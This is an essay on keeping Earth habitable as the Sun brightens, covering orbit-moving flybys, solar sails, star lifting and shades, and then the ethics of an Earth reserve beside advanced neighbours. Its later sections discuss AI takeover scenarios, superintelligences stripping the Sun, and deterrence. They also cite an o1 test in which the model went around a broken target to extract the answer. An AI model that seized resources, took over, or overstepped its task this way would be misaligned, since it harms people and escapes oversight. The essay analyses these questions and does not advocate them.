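Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so if the Sun were 10% brighter, Earth would receive today's amount of sunlight at √1.1 AU, or about 1.049 AU. A year there would last 392 days. Moving Earth there would increase its orbital energy by about 1.2 × 10³² joules, as much as the Sun emits in four days.

*Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) describes a way to move Earth outwards using energy taken mostly from Jupiter. A large asteroid, or an icy body from beyond Neptune, carries the energy. It has a mass of about 10¹⁹ kg, is roughly 200 km wide, and follows a very long orbit that takes it hundreds of AU from the Sun and brings it back about every 6,000 years. On its way in, it crosses just ahead of Earth. Its gravity pulls Earth forwards into a slightly larger orbit, while Earth's gravity slows the body down. The body then passes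 Jupiter and regains the lost energy, which moves Jupiter slightly closer to the Sun. A small push near the far end of the body's orbit sets it up for the next pass.

Each pass gives Earth about 10²⁷ joules. Korycansky and colleagues estimated that moving Earth to 1.5 AU, which would suit a Sun more than twice as bright, would take about a million passes. Reaching 1.05 AU would take about 120,000, or one pass roughly every 8,000 years for the next billion years.

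People would have to supply much less energy than Earth gains. Korycansky and colleagues allow 100 m/s of course corrections per pass, which would take about 10²³ joules. Fusing the deuterium in a block of the body's own ice about 2.2 km across would provide that energy, though the reaction also needs lithium from a much larger mass of rock. Passing Saturn as well could reduce the corrections to almost nothing, but the planets line up precisely enough only about once in 200,000 years, so Korycansky and colleagues would accept rougher alignments.

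The body passes about 3,600 km above the ground. Earth travels 30 km every second, so if the body arrived two minutes late, it would hit the planet. At 40 km/s it would release around 8 × 10²⁷ joules, twice the energy needed to boil the oceans. Korycansky and colleagues expect such an impact to sterilise Earth at least down to the level of bacteria. Within their correction budget, a course change about a day beforehand could still shift the arrival by 10 to 100 seconds. But to keep the total risk from 120,000 passes below one in a thousand, the chance of an impact on each pass would have to be below one in 120 million. No machine has a record of reliability anywhere near that, and this one has to be maintained for longer than animals have existed.

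Earth would probably lose the Moon unless the Moon was moved too. Bodies passing inside the Moon's orbit tend to pull it loose, and Earth's axis could then tip. Since the Moon has 1/81 of Earth's mass, Korycansky and colleagues suggest that a similarly small proportion of extra passes, about 1,500 in this case, could bring it along. The passing body would also raise tides on Earth with around ten times the force of the Moon's, though only for minutes. Repeated pulls could speed up Earth's rotation, so the operators would have to alternate inbound passes with outbound ones, which slow it down.

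The other planets are a smaller worry for a move this small. Jupiter would end up about 0.004 AU closer to the Sun, a fiftieth of the shift that looked dangerous in Horner and colleagues' simulations. At about 1.017 AU, Earth would cross a resonance with Venus, where five orbits of Venus take as long as three of Earth's. Korycansky and colleagues propose more frequent passes to move Earth through such resonances faster. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* reports a simulation with Earth at 1.2 AU that stayed stable for 100 million years. That is encouraging, but the simulation covered a short period, since Kaib and Raymond found that disturbed systems usually took more than a billion years to lose a planet.

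The same paper replaces the single body with a stream of oxygen from Jupiter, which would pass close to Earth and pull on it in the same way. By its formulas, moving Earth to 1.05 AU would take about one Mars mass of oxygen, or 20,000 tonnes a second for a billion years. If a stream 1,000 km wide hit Earth by accident, it would heat the upper air beneath it with around 2,000 W/m², about 1.5 times the intensity of direct sunlight, so the paper's comparison of a hit to a thunderstorm is optimistic. But the operators could turn the stream off, and no single error could end life on Earth.

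### Towing Earth with a sail

Colin McInnes suggested in 2002 that Earth could be moved without flybys. *The Cosmic Hitchhikers Hypothesis* (2022) summarises his method as using a large reflective sail to produce thrust from the pressure of sunlight. The sail would hover near Earth, tilted so that the light pushed it forwards along the planet's orbit. Earth's gravity would keep the sail from flying away, and the sail's gravity would pull Earth along.

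Sunlight pushes only weakly, so the sail has to be enormous. Moving Earth to 1.05 AU in a billion years takes a forward force of about 1.3 × 10¹¹ newtons. To supply it, a perfect mirror at the best angle would need an area of about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ km², equal to a disc 17 times as wide as Earth. Made of iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the sail would have a mass of about 300 billion tonnes, which is 3,000 times that of Angel's scaled-up shade but less than a thirty-thousandth of the passing body's. It would hover nearly twice as far from Earth as the Moon is.

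A sail outside the Moon's orbit would tow the Moon as well, and it could not sterilise Earth if it drifted off course. It would need steady steering and extensive repair. If the operators abandoned it, Earth would keep the distance it had gained, and the Sun would take another 110 million years to brighten by 1%. Every method of moving the planet has this advantage over a shade.

A shade could block the excess sunlight while a sail moved Earth outwards, and the shade's builders could remove it whenever Earth had moved far enough not to need it. If the shade never blocked more than 1% of sunlight, its failure would cause little harm.

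### Making the Sun dimmer

The physicist David Criswell coined the term "star lifting" in 1985 for taking matter out of a star. With less mass pressing on the core, fusion slows and the star gives off less light. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated how quickly a civilisation would have to remove matter to keep the sunlight on a planet constant.

If the matter leaves the solar system, Earth also moves outwards. A slow loss of solar mass does not change Earth's angular momentum, so the size of its orbit r grows as the Sun's mass M shrinks, and Mr stays constant. The sunlight S reaching Earth depends on the Sun's output L and on r:

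S ∝ L / r² ∝ L M².

For stars like the Sun, luminosity (L) is roughly proportional to M⁴ or M⁵, where M is the star's mass. Removing mass from the Sun would also widen Earth's orbit, so sunlight on Earth varies as M⁶ or M⁷. Removing 1% of the Sun's mass would therefore cut sunlight on Earth by 6 to 7%, with about 2 percentage points of that coming from the wider orbit.

Offsetting a 10% brightening would require removing 1.4 to 1.6% of the Sun's mass, or about 15 times the mass of Jupiter. If the builders stored the matter inside Earth's orbit, the orbit would not widen, so they would have to remove around 2%. Removing the 1.4 to 1.6% over a billion years means removing nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ kg a year. Scoggins and Kipping get about 2 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. (*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* gives their figure as 5 × 10¹⁹ kg.)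 Even the 2 × 10¹⁹ kg rate is several hundred times what the solar wind carries away.

Scoggins and Kipping estimate that lifting matter against the Sun's gravity at that rate takes at least 0.03% of the Sun's output, or about 3% if lasers heat the surface until gas escapes. Star lifting therefore needs a swarm. The Sun would radiate most of that 3% back out, so through a window in the swarm it could look up to 3% brighter, which is three times the margin for Earth's climate. The builders could avoid this by heating only regions that face away from Earth, such as the poles.

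Published estimates disagree about how much removing matter from the Sun would extend its life. Scoggins and Kipping find that the Sun could fuse hydrogen in its core for 6 to 10 billion years beyond its natural span. The simulation in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* extends that phase by only 0.4 billion years. The difference probably comes from the helium that has already built up in the core. Scoggins and Kipping combined models of stars that were born lighter, and they acknowledge that a star reduced to the same mass would have less hydrogen left in its core. The simulation removes mass from the present Sun, so it is more reliable on this point.

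The paper also warns that removing too much matter from the Sun could make Earth too cold. At a removal rate of 5 × 10¹⁹ kg a year, Earth stays in what the paper defines as the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. But by the end of the removal, the Sun has 88% of its present brightness and Earth orbits at 1.15 AU. Earth then receives only two thirds of today's sunlight, and a simple energy balance puts its effective temperature 25 K lower. It would freeze with today's atmosphere, but the paper's definition of "habitable" allows for much more greenhouse gas.

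### The remedies side by side

For a Sun 10% brighter, with all quantities approximate:

| Remedy | What it takes | Upkeep | If the work stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shade near L1 | 25 million km², at least 100 million tonnes | Steering every few weeks, 2 million tonnes of replacements a year | The full 10% returns within months |
| Passing body | 10¹⁹ kg, 120,000 passes | One precisely aimed pass every 8,000 years | Earth keeps the distance gained, but an uncontrolled body could hit it |
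| Solar sail | 36 billion km², 300 billion tonnes | Steering and repair for a billion years | Earth keeps the distance gained |
| Star lifting | 15 Jupiter masses | 0.03 to 3% of the Sun's output for a billion years | The Sun resumes its slow brightening |

The shade is the only one of the four options that people could build within decades or easily take down, so it suits a civilisation that starts late or is unsure how the climate will respond. Star lifting takes vastly more energy than moving Earth, as Scoggins and Kipping point out. But if the lifted matter stays close to the Sun, star lifting keeps the sunlight steady on every planet at once, which would matter to people who had settled on Mars.

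Neighbours with an inner swarm would not need a separate shade, because some of their collectors could stay facing the Sun as they crossed the window. In a swarm with the area of one full sphere, about one in ten would be enough to cut the brighter sunlight reaching Earth by 9%, and the swarm would gain a little power. The neighbours would have to count these collectors carefully, because an error of a tenth in their number would change Earth's sunlight by about 1%.

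### Neighbours who mine the Sun

Star lifting could also destroy the climate it is meant to protect. Some people who expect AI systems to become far more intelligent than humans think those systems will take the Sun apart, perhaps within 10,000 years. Computers need matter as well as energy, and the Sun holds more than 99% of the solar system's matter. Taking it apart could also save hydrogen that it would otherwise burn.

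Removing 1.5% of the Sun's mass would save Earth a billion years from now, but doing so today could cover the planet in ice. Removing 1% today would cool Earth by 4 to 5 K before climate feedbacks, once the Sun had settled at its new brightness. In some climate models, Earth freezes over completely when sunlight falls 6 to 9% below today's level.

The obvious objection to taking matter from the Sun is the energy required. Lifting the whole Sun out of its own gravity would take roughly as much energy as it emits in 20 million years. The Sun's internal heat could supply about half, but removing everything in 10,000 years would still take around a thousand times its present output. Using sunlight alone, a full swarm with perfect machinery would need about 300,000 years to remove the first 1%. By then, volcanic carbon dioxide would have started to build up and offset part of the cooling. A swarm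 that captured all the sunlight would also have already darkened Earth, unless it left a gap for Earth's sunlight.

Fusion could solve the power shortage, because fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kg off the Sun. The miners would need to fuse only a tiny share of what they collected. Their main problem would be waste heat, which would make dismantling the Sun in 10,000 years more likely to overheat an unprotected Earth than to freeze it. If they used a thousand times the Sun's output and 1% of that escaped evenly in all directions as heat, Earth would receive ten times as much power as it now does from sunlight.

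The swarm's owners might also mine the Sun to prolong its life, because small stars last far longer. Scoggins and Kipping suggest initially removing mass at ten times the rate that would keep Earth's sunlight constant, and reducing the Sun to a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass. If the owners gradually fed the stored hydrogen back, the Sun could shine for about 50 trillion years. It would be about a thousandth as bright as today, so Earth would need another source of light or a much closer orbit.

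People who support dismantling the Sun answer that its owners could light Earth artificially with relatively little energy. Removing the first 1% of the Sun's mass would cut Earth's sunlight by 6 to 7%, and lasers could replace that light using about 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. For a planet with no Sun at all, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* describes reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere that fuse helium with hydrogen and beam the energy to Earth as daylight. The paper's energy figures imply that the reactors would use about 1,300 kg of fuel a second, although its text gives 300 kg. The giant planets hold enough fuel for nine million billion years.

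Taking matter from the Sun could change Earth's orbit, even if the miners replaced the lost sunlight. If they slowly sent half the Sun's mass out of the solar system, Earth would drift out to 2 AU, and any beam aimed at it would have to follow. If half left in much less than a year, Earth would escape into interstellar space. The miners could prevent both by keeping the matter evenly spread inside Earth's orbit, where it would pull on the planet exactly as the Sun does now.

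## Whether a reserve can be left alone

Shades, passing bodies, sails and star lifting all work from space, where the people of an Earth reserve might own nothing. That suggests an argument that sparing Earth is not enough, and that somebody has to look after it:

1. Without intervention, Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years.
2. Every adequate remedy acts from space.
3. The reserve's people do not control the space around them.
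4. So the reserve lasts only if its neighbours act for it.

Writers on the brightening Sun usually assume that the people in danger will be the ones who protect Earth. *Starry Messages* (2010), a paper about searching for traces of alien engineering, expects "our descendants" to take drastic steps before Earth gets too hot. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* requires that nobody should have to leave Earth, and relies on Earth's own civilisation to build the safeguards. If Earth is a reserve with neighbours, its inhabitants may be unable to protect it themselves and may have to depend on those neighbours.

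### Who has to survive, and for how long

Earth's air should stay breathable for roughly a billion years. Most land may become too hot for people after about 250 million years, while land plants could last nearly two billion years if Graham and colleagues are right about weathering. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with constant carbon dioxide, the area suitable for complex life grows for 1.5 billion years, because the polar ice melts and plants can move in, but it is gone by two billion years.

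If the reserve exists for humans as they are now, evolution or extinction will probably end its purpose long before the brightening Sun does. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, during which the Sun brightens by only 0.009%. But Baum and Owe want to preserve other Earth life as well. Life has already lasted for more than three billion years, so on their view the Sun's brightening is a real threat to the reserve's purpose.

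Even then, each generation of neighbours could renew the promise, provided that earlier ones had left enough room and material for a shade. Nobody would have to commit to a billion years of work in advance. A shade for a Sun 10% brighter would weigh at least 100 million tonnes, about 1.4 times as much as the asteroid Bennu. Replacing 2 million tonnes of it every year for a billion years would take another 2 × 10¹⁸ kg, or about a thousandth of the asteroid belt, if nobody recycled the old discs. The neighbours would give up little by reserving that much, but they would have to do so before they used up the belt.

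### Buying time from the ground

People on Earth could cool the planet without going to space by putting less carbon dioxide in the air. They could do this by spreading crushed rock that reacts with the gas. Interpolating between Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations gives the time before Earth warms by 12 K, Balbi and Lingam's limit for humans:

| Carbon dioxide in the air | Time until 12 K of warming | Plants outdoors |
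| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 ppm | 0.9 billion years | All kinds |
| 180 ppm | 1.2 billion years | Trees, wheat and rice grow poorly |
| 11 ppm | 2 billion years | C4 plants such as maize barely grow |

Lowering carbon dioxide to 180 ppm, about the level during the last ice age, would therefore add nearly 300 million years. If it fell further, the reserve would lose its forests. Better crops could help people but not the forests. Since 2008, an international project has been trying to give rice the C4 form of photosynthesis, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention breeding and synthetic biology as ways to make plants more efficient. All these dates depend on Haqq-Misra and Wolf's climate model. In the model Leconte and colleagues used, a runaway greenhouse could begin after about 1.1 billion years with carbon dioxide near today's level.

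Reflecting more sunlight would also delay Earth's overheating as the Sun brightens. Sulphur dioxide released into the stratosphere forms a reflective haze, as it does after large volcanic eruptions. *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?* (Niemeier and Timmreck, 2015) found that each extra tonne cools less than the one before, partly because the droplets grow larger and fall out sooner. Its results imply that 45 million tonnes of sulphur a year, roughly what human activity now emits, would offset a 2.3% brightening, which the Sun will take about 260 million years to reach. Extrapolating to a 10% brightening gives more than 2 billion tonnes a year, which would come down as acid rain.

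Whitening the ground is cleaner but takes up land. Covering 20 million km² of hot desert with white material would make Earth lose about 4 W/m² more energy, if the material reflected an extra half of the light reaching it and three quarters of the reflected light escaped to space. That would offset nearly 200 million years of the Sun's brightening. Offsetting the full 10% brightening with floating reflectors would take roughly 100 million km², more than a quarter of the ocean. A shade in space would need a quarter of that area, because it always faces the Sun and has no clouds in front of it.

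People could survive even longer by growing food in sealed greenhouses. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite an experiment that used common biological materials to grow green algae in Mars-like air, so food production need not depend on the air outside. If the greenhouses had their own carbon dioxide, people could remove nearly all of the gas from the open air. In their model, this would keep Earth as cool as today for two billion years. But it would also starve almost every wild land plant and defeat most of the reserve's purpose.

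Measures on Earth could therefore delay the need for a shade by a few hundred million years without destroying the forests. They cannot replace a shade permanently, and they cannot restore sunlight that a swarm has blocked.

### A shade of their own

The reserve's people could also build the shade themselves. Angel designed his discs for launch from the ground, so the builders would not need mines on the Moon or the asteroids. SpaceX's example for its data centres uses a launch rate of a million tonnes a year. At that rate, people could launch the whole 100-million-tonne shade in a century, but they would then need to double the rate to replace worn-out discs.

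They would need the right to cross the space between Earth and the shade, and to keep other people's traffic out of the area around it. The lightest shade in Sánchez and McInnes's calculations sits 2.44 million km from Earth. A spherical reserve around Earth with a radius of 2.5 million km would contain both the shade and the Moon, and would cover only 0.007% of the sky as seen from the Sun. Present law would not secure its border, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every nation use space and forbids national claims to any part of it.

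A complete shade against the red-giant Sun would need far more territory. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* proposes taking carbon for the shade's tether from the asteroid belt and material for its fabric from the Moon. Reactors in Jupiter's atmosphere would supply the replacement sunlight through relay stations that share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter. People confined to a small reserve could build none of this without their neighbours' permission, though they would have more than five billion years to get it or to change the border.

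If the reserve's people owned a shade, they would depend much less on their neighbours for protection against a brighter Sun. But a shade can only remove light, so it would not help if a swarm's collectors drifted into the sunlight window. The people of Earth would then have to move the collectors or grow their food under lamps. The argument therefore gives the wrong reason for its conclusion, since a reserve would need its neighbours' continual attention because of an active swarm and not because of the Sun.

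### Restraint and care

The neighbours could have two kinds of duty to Earth, restraint and care. Restraint means not letting their own activities make Earth uninhabitable. They would have to keep the window clear, send little waste heat towards Earth, control their debris and move large masses safely. Care means protecting Earth from dangers they did not create, by shading it, deflecting natural asteroids and repairing damage. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot made a similar distinction between negative duties, to avoid harming people, and positive duties, to help them, and argued that negative duties are generally stricter. Many people who think the neighbours owe Earth restraint may therefore doubt that they owe it care.

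Restraint sounds like the easier of the two, but beside a swarm it takes constant work:

| Duty | Kind | How soon neglect could affect Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering collectors out of the window | Restraint | Hours, if all steering fails |
| Aiming waste heat away from Earth | Restraint | Months |
| Removing dead collectors | Restraint | About 10 years, if one in a thousand fails each year |
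| Correcting the orbits of mined planets | Restraint | Usually hundreds of millions of years |
| Deflecting natural asteroids | Care | One global catastrophe every 500,000 years or so |
| Shading Earth | Care | 110 million years for 1% more sunlight |

Neighbours who ignored Earth would therefore start to change its climate within about a decade. The Sun takes about ten million times as long to cause a change of the same size. Without a swarm, the neighbours could leave Earth alone for tens of millions of years before its sunlight changed enough to matter, although asteroids would still occasionally hit it.

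Care of the reserve can be delayed, but not indefinitely. Once the Sun has overheated Earth, a shade could restore the climate, but not the people or the forests. *Transit Detection of a "Starshade" at the Inner Lagrange Point* (2017) describes how carbonate rocks would break down in the heat and release carbon dioxide at about 90 times the pressure of today's atmosphere, leaving a planet like Venus. A large enough shade could then cool the planet until water rained out and weathering resumed.

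Stopping care can do more damage than never having started it, as when an old shade fails. Operators who let one fail could hardly say they were only declining to help. Anyone who builds a shade takes on a duty to keep it running, or to withdraw it slowly enough for life to adapt.

Nature reserves on Earth can also be hard to leave alone. The Oostvaardersplassen in the Netherlands became known for letting herds of cattle, horses and deer live with little human interference. In the winter of 2017–18, more than 3,000 of the animals died, most of them shot by rangers because they were starving. After public protests, the province decided to limit the herds. Even under the earlier policy, the reserve depended on people running pumps outside it, because it lies below sea level and would otherwise flood. Scott and colleagues (2010) found in *Conservation-reliant species and the future of conservation*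 that 84% of the species protected under the US Endangered Species Act would need continuing help even after their numbers recovered.

### If the neighbours leave

Suppose Earth's neighbours have built a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, with the total area of a full sphere at that distance and mirrors as heavy as those in the Mercury plan. The mirrors turn edge-on to let sunlight reach Earth, and the radiators direct heat away from it. Then the neighbours switch everything off and leave for another star.

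If the mirrors keep facing the Sun, they fill the window within a few hours and Earth's sunlight falls to 37% of today's level. The radiators also lose their aim, so Earth receives about 215 W/m² of infrared. In the one-layer climate model used earlier for waste heat, the ground eventually settles at about 282 K, 6 K colder than today. That is above freezing, but there is too little sunlight for normal harvests.

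The outcome depends on how the neighbours arranged the orbits. If the orbits cross, collisions break up the swarm within weeks. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a filled swarm on random orbits would "immediately self-destruct" if left to itself. Timed quarter-year orbits would not help, because they also cross. With mirrors this heavy, the dust could leave Earth dark for about 80 years. Only people with indoor farms and their own power supply would survive.

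Nested belts, whose orbits do not cross, would last longer. Mirrors that began to tumble would block sunlight with only half their area on average, so Earth's sunlight might recover to about 60%. But sunlight pushes differently on each tumbling mirror. The formula in *Ground to Dust* implies that this push could move a mirror of this weight onto a completely different orbit in as little as 200 years, and neighbouring belts would start to cross well before then. A heavier collector, at a tonne per square metre, would take at least 50,000 years to move that far. Jupiter's gravity would disturb even the heavier collectors after several hundred thousand years, so a swarm that had looked stable for generations could still shatter.

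The neighbours could avoid this by dismantling the swarm before they left. In nested belts, collectors sharing an orbit move at nearly the same speed, so they could dock gently and form a few large bodies that block almost no light. Lacki suggests covering collectors with hooks so that they stick together in slow collisions. He counts the resulting gaps as a disadvantage because the swarm would catch less light, but they would make Earth safer. A rule the FCC adopted in 2022 is a small precedent for such a duty to clean up. Under it, satellites launched into low orbit since the end of September 2024 must come down within five years of finishing their missions.

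Another option is to leave machines behind to maintain the swarm. Lacki imagines robots that build new collectors from the fragments of broken ones. They would also have to mine fresh material, because sunlight would blow away the finest dust. He wonders whether machines that copy themselves might evolve to ignore the swarm and let it fall apart. Even if they maintained it, Earth would still have neighbours, because the machines would make every decision that affected its sunlight.

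If the neighbours departed and left nothing in orbit, the original argument would no longer apply. Nobody else would control the space around Earth, and Earth's people would have tens of millions of years to learn how to build a shade. The main danger in being abandoned comes from anything the neighbours leave in orbit.

### Who controls the shade

Whoever runs a shade controls Earth's climate. With the Sun 10% brighter, an operator who doubled the size of the shade would cut sunlight to about 10% below today's level, enough to freeze the whole planet in some climate models. If the shade were made of opaque discs, the operator could also remove its effect within hours by turning them edge-on. People on Earth would find it hard to ignore a threat to do either, even if it were never carried out.

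The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, people living under a kind neighbour's shade would be comfortable but not free. Whoever can deflect asteroids has the same kind of power, because the same technology can steer them towards Earth.

Dividing control would reduce the danger. If ten independent groups each ran a tenth of the shade, one group's withdrawal would raise Earth's sunlight by no more than about 1%. The reserve's people could also keep their own spare discs near L1, along with the factories and skills to make more. A spare shade would protect them if someone removed the main one, but they would need a way to move or destroy discs if someone added too many. They would also have to agree on a temperature, because people in cold countries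 might want less shade than people in hot ones.

If the neighbours have an inner swarm, running the reserve's shade gives them little extra power, because they can already darken Earth. The choice of operator matters most if they have no swarm or have dismantled it, because letting them run the shade would then make the reserve depend on them when it didn't have to.

### Promises longer than institutions

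No human institution has kept a promise for anything like the time a shade would have to work. Some Dutch water boards, which look after dykes and drainage, date from the thirteenth century, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the time the Sun takes to brighten by 1%. Under US rules, planners of nuclear waste sites can't rely on guards or maintenance for more than 100 years after disposal, so the waste has to stay safe behind rock and other barriers that need no staff. An active swarm has no equivalent of these barriers, because its window needs constant upkeep.

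Advanced AI might make much longer commitments possible. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An AI system could keep many digital copies of its goals, with error correction, so that damage to one copy would not alter the rest. The institution could also consult a stored copy of a mind that understood the original purpose when it faced a new question. This would also address Lacki's worry about evolving machines, as long as every new machine checked its instructions against the originals.

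Finnveden and colleagues claim that a lasting institution of this kind is technically possible, but only if it has enough power to defend itself against every rival. Its creators would therefore need the support of most of the world's economic and military powers. Neighbours who competed with each other, or who valued the freedom to change their minds, might never set one up. A dominant institution with no interest in Earth could be just as permanent.

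A permanent promise could also make a mistake permanent. Suppose the neighbours promised to hold Earth's sunlight at exactly today's level. That would work for a long time, but once plate tectonics ended and volcanoes stopped replacing carbon dioxide, the planet would cool and its plants would starve, even though the neighbours had kept their promise. It would be safer to promise the result, a planet where people and forests can live outdoors, and let the operators adjust the method. The reserve's people would then need some way to overrule operators who misjudged the result.

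## Whether a low cost protects Earth

Earth's neighbours will promise to protect it only if they want to. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against the claim that Earth would be safe even without such a promise. He attributes this claim to supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster AI development. They reason that the solar system is so large that a powerful AI would lose little by sparing one planet and its sunlight.

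### The man with $170 billion

Yudkowsky compares the Sun's output with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, which he puts at $170 billion. Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault could afford to send $77 to a stranger who asked for it, but he doesn't. About two billion such payments would use up his fortune, and there are far more possible things to pay for. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with no interest in Earth would not leave a hole in its swarm for Earth.

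The argument assumes that somebody wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky accepts that some AIs might be content with very little, but he expects companies to keep building more ambitious ones. If an AI escaped to the woods and lived harmlessly on a one-kilowatt solar panel, he argues, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and make it output the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want all of a star's energy. His point about competition is stronger, because one expansionist builder among many would be enough to produce a swarm.

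Yudkowsky says his argument refutes only the step from "the solar system is large" to "Earth is safe". It leaves open whether an AI might care about people, which he doubts for other reasons. He adds that if an AI did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. The same figure weakens the case for keeping Earth as a reserve, because neighbours who cared only about keeping people alive could do it without forests, oceans or Earth.

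### Trade, law and the cost of a fight

Perhaps people could pay for their sunlight. Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania instead makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, each still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

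The theorem compares trading with not trading, and does not cover the case in which Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work of many was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Similarly, Earth would be worth keeping on economic grounds only if people could produce more from its sunlight than their neighbours could. Solar cells that converted a quarter of the light Earth intercepts would supply more than 2,000 times the world's energy use in 2019. It is hard to think of anything people could sell that would be worth that much energy to a civilisation with better factories and faster minds.

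An AI would also lose something by taking Earth's sunlight. Matthew Barnett, replying under Yudkowsky's essay, points out that countries with tiny armies live safely beside powerful ones. An AI that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance and the laws that protect them, and other AIs might stop trusting it. Barnett argues that these losses would only have to exceed the gain to deter an attack. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it would probably lose more than it gained. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes a similar case, because many social scientists think the sides in a war usually lose more than they would by compromising.

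Barnett's argument is stronger because Earth's sunlight would be worth so little to the neighbours. If taking it would raise their income by half a billionth, any penalty larger than that should deter them. Other commenters answered that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before a fight began, so it would face almost no penalty. John Clark Levin thinks people would fight back against an industrial expansion that threatened them, so he expects an AI takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction.

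Barnett's argument works best before a swarm exists. Once collectors surround the Sun, their owners could end life on Earth without attacking anyone, by no longer turning the collectors edge-on. People on Earth could do little to retaliate, so other powers in the solar system would have to deter the owners. If a single owner held the whole swarm, there would be no other power for it to fear. If several owners were bound by a law that protects Earth's light, an owner who broke it might lose far more than half a billionth of its income.

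### Caring a little

Deterrence would matter less if the neighbours cared about Earth even slightly. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would use the Sun and the biosphere for its own purposes, and would want to stop humanity from building a rival AI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that complete indifference is unlikely. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive could be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend much more than that on many minor concerns, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano has also pointed out that humans, the only example we have of such intelligent minds, care at least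 a little about weaker animals.

Soares answers that making an AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values. He also doubts that slight care would preserve the people who now exist. An AI that liked something about humans might build an improved imitation of them, just as people who wanted to preserve wild nature might redesign it to end animal suffering. Such an AI could replace everyone on Earth even if it kept the planet sunlit and temperate.

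Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. He worried more about wars between AIs, and about AIs with plans for Earth, than about indifference. He also thought by-products of rapid industrial growth were a more likely danger than a Dyson sphere. This is consistent with how quickly waste heat from a fast-growing industry could overheat the planet.

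Some commenters objected to the comparison with Arnault because he does give money away, about $100 million by one estimate, which is more than a million times $77. Others replied that he gives it to causes he has chosen, which is Yudkowsky's point. But Earth differs from a random cause because it is the only inhabited planet in the solar system and the AIs would have come from it.

National parks are a weak precedent for sparing Earth because it is small. One commenter guessed that Earth's share of the planets' mass is similar to or lower than the share of land in national parks. Earth has only 0.2% of the planets' mass, whereas protected areas of all kinds cover about a sixth of its land. But governments have often put parks on land too steep, dry or cold to farm, and another commenter noted that the comparison changes if land is counted by its economic value. Earth would be prime land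 for miners because it contains half the rock of the inner planets. Parks also exist because people wanted them, so they don't show that a place will be protected just because it is small.

Raemon's commenter expected that an AI nice enough to spare Earth would also send it light. That seems right for neighbours who act out of kindness. They would already have given up Earth's matter, and Earth's share of planetary mass is about five million times its share of sunlight. But neighbours might spare Earth for other reasons. A treaty might protect its surface but not its sunlight, or miners might leave it alone while Mercury and Venus were easier to mine. Even kind neighbours would have to do more than send light, because their waste heat could still overheat the planet.

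Another argument is that an AI would spare its creators in case it is living in a simulation built to test it. If sparing Earth means giving up only half a billionth of its energy, even a one-in-a-million chance of being tested might seem a good enough reason to do so. But the AI can imagine many other tests, including some that reward it for using every watt. The argument works only if tests that reward sparing Earth are more likely than tests that reward the opposite.

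### What a reserve would cost

An AI that cares slightly about humans may not care enough to keep them alive. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay $1 for a person's survival in an economy that was turning Earth into a swarm. Air, food and shelter would then cost more than $1. Whether slight care is enough therefore depends on the full cost of a reserve, which includes more than the intercepted sunlight.

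The table shows each item as a share of what the neighbours could otherwise have, and then as the same share of a $170 billion fortune. The dollar figures only show scale and should not be added together, because light, rock and time are not really interchangeable.

| Item | Share lost with a crude arrangement | On $170 billion | With better design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light that lands on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | $77 | The same |
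| Light that passes through the window and misses Earth | 0.0014% of the output | $2 million | Almost nothing |
| Limits on waste heat | 97% of the output | $164 billion | No light, but up to 4% of the rock outside Earth |
| Earth's own matter | 51% of the inner planets' mass, or 0.2% of all planetary mass | $86 billion, or $380 million | The same |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of future sunlight | $30 | Perhaps a few months or less |
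| A shade, with a billion years of replacements | 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the rock outside Earth | $60,000 | Almost nothing |

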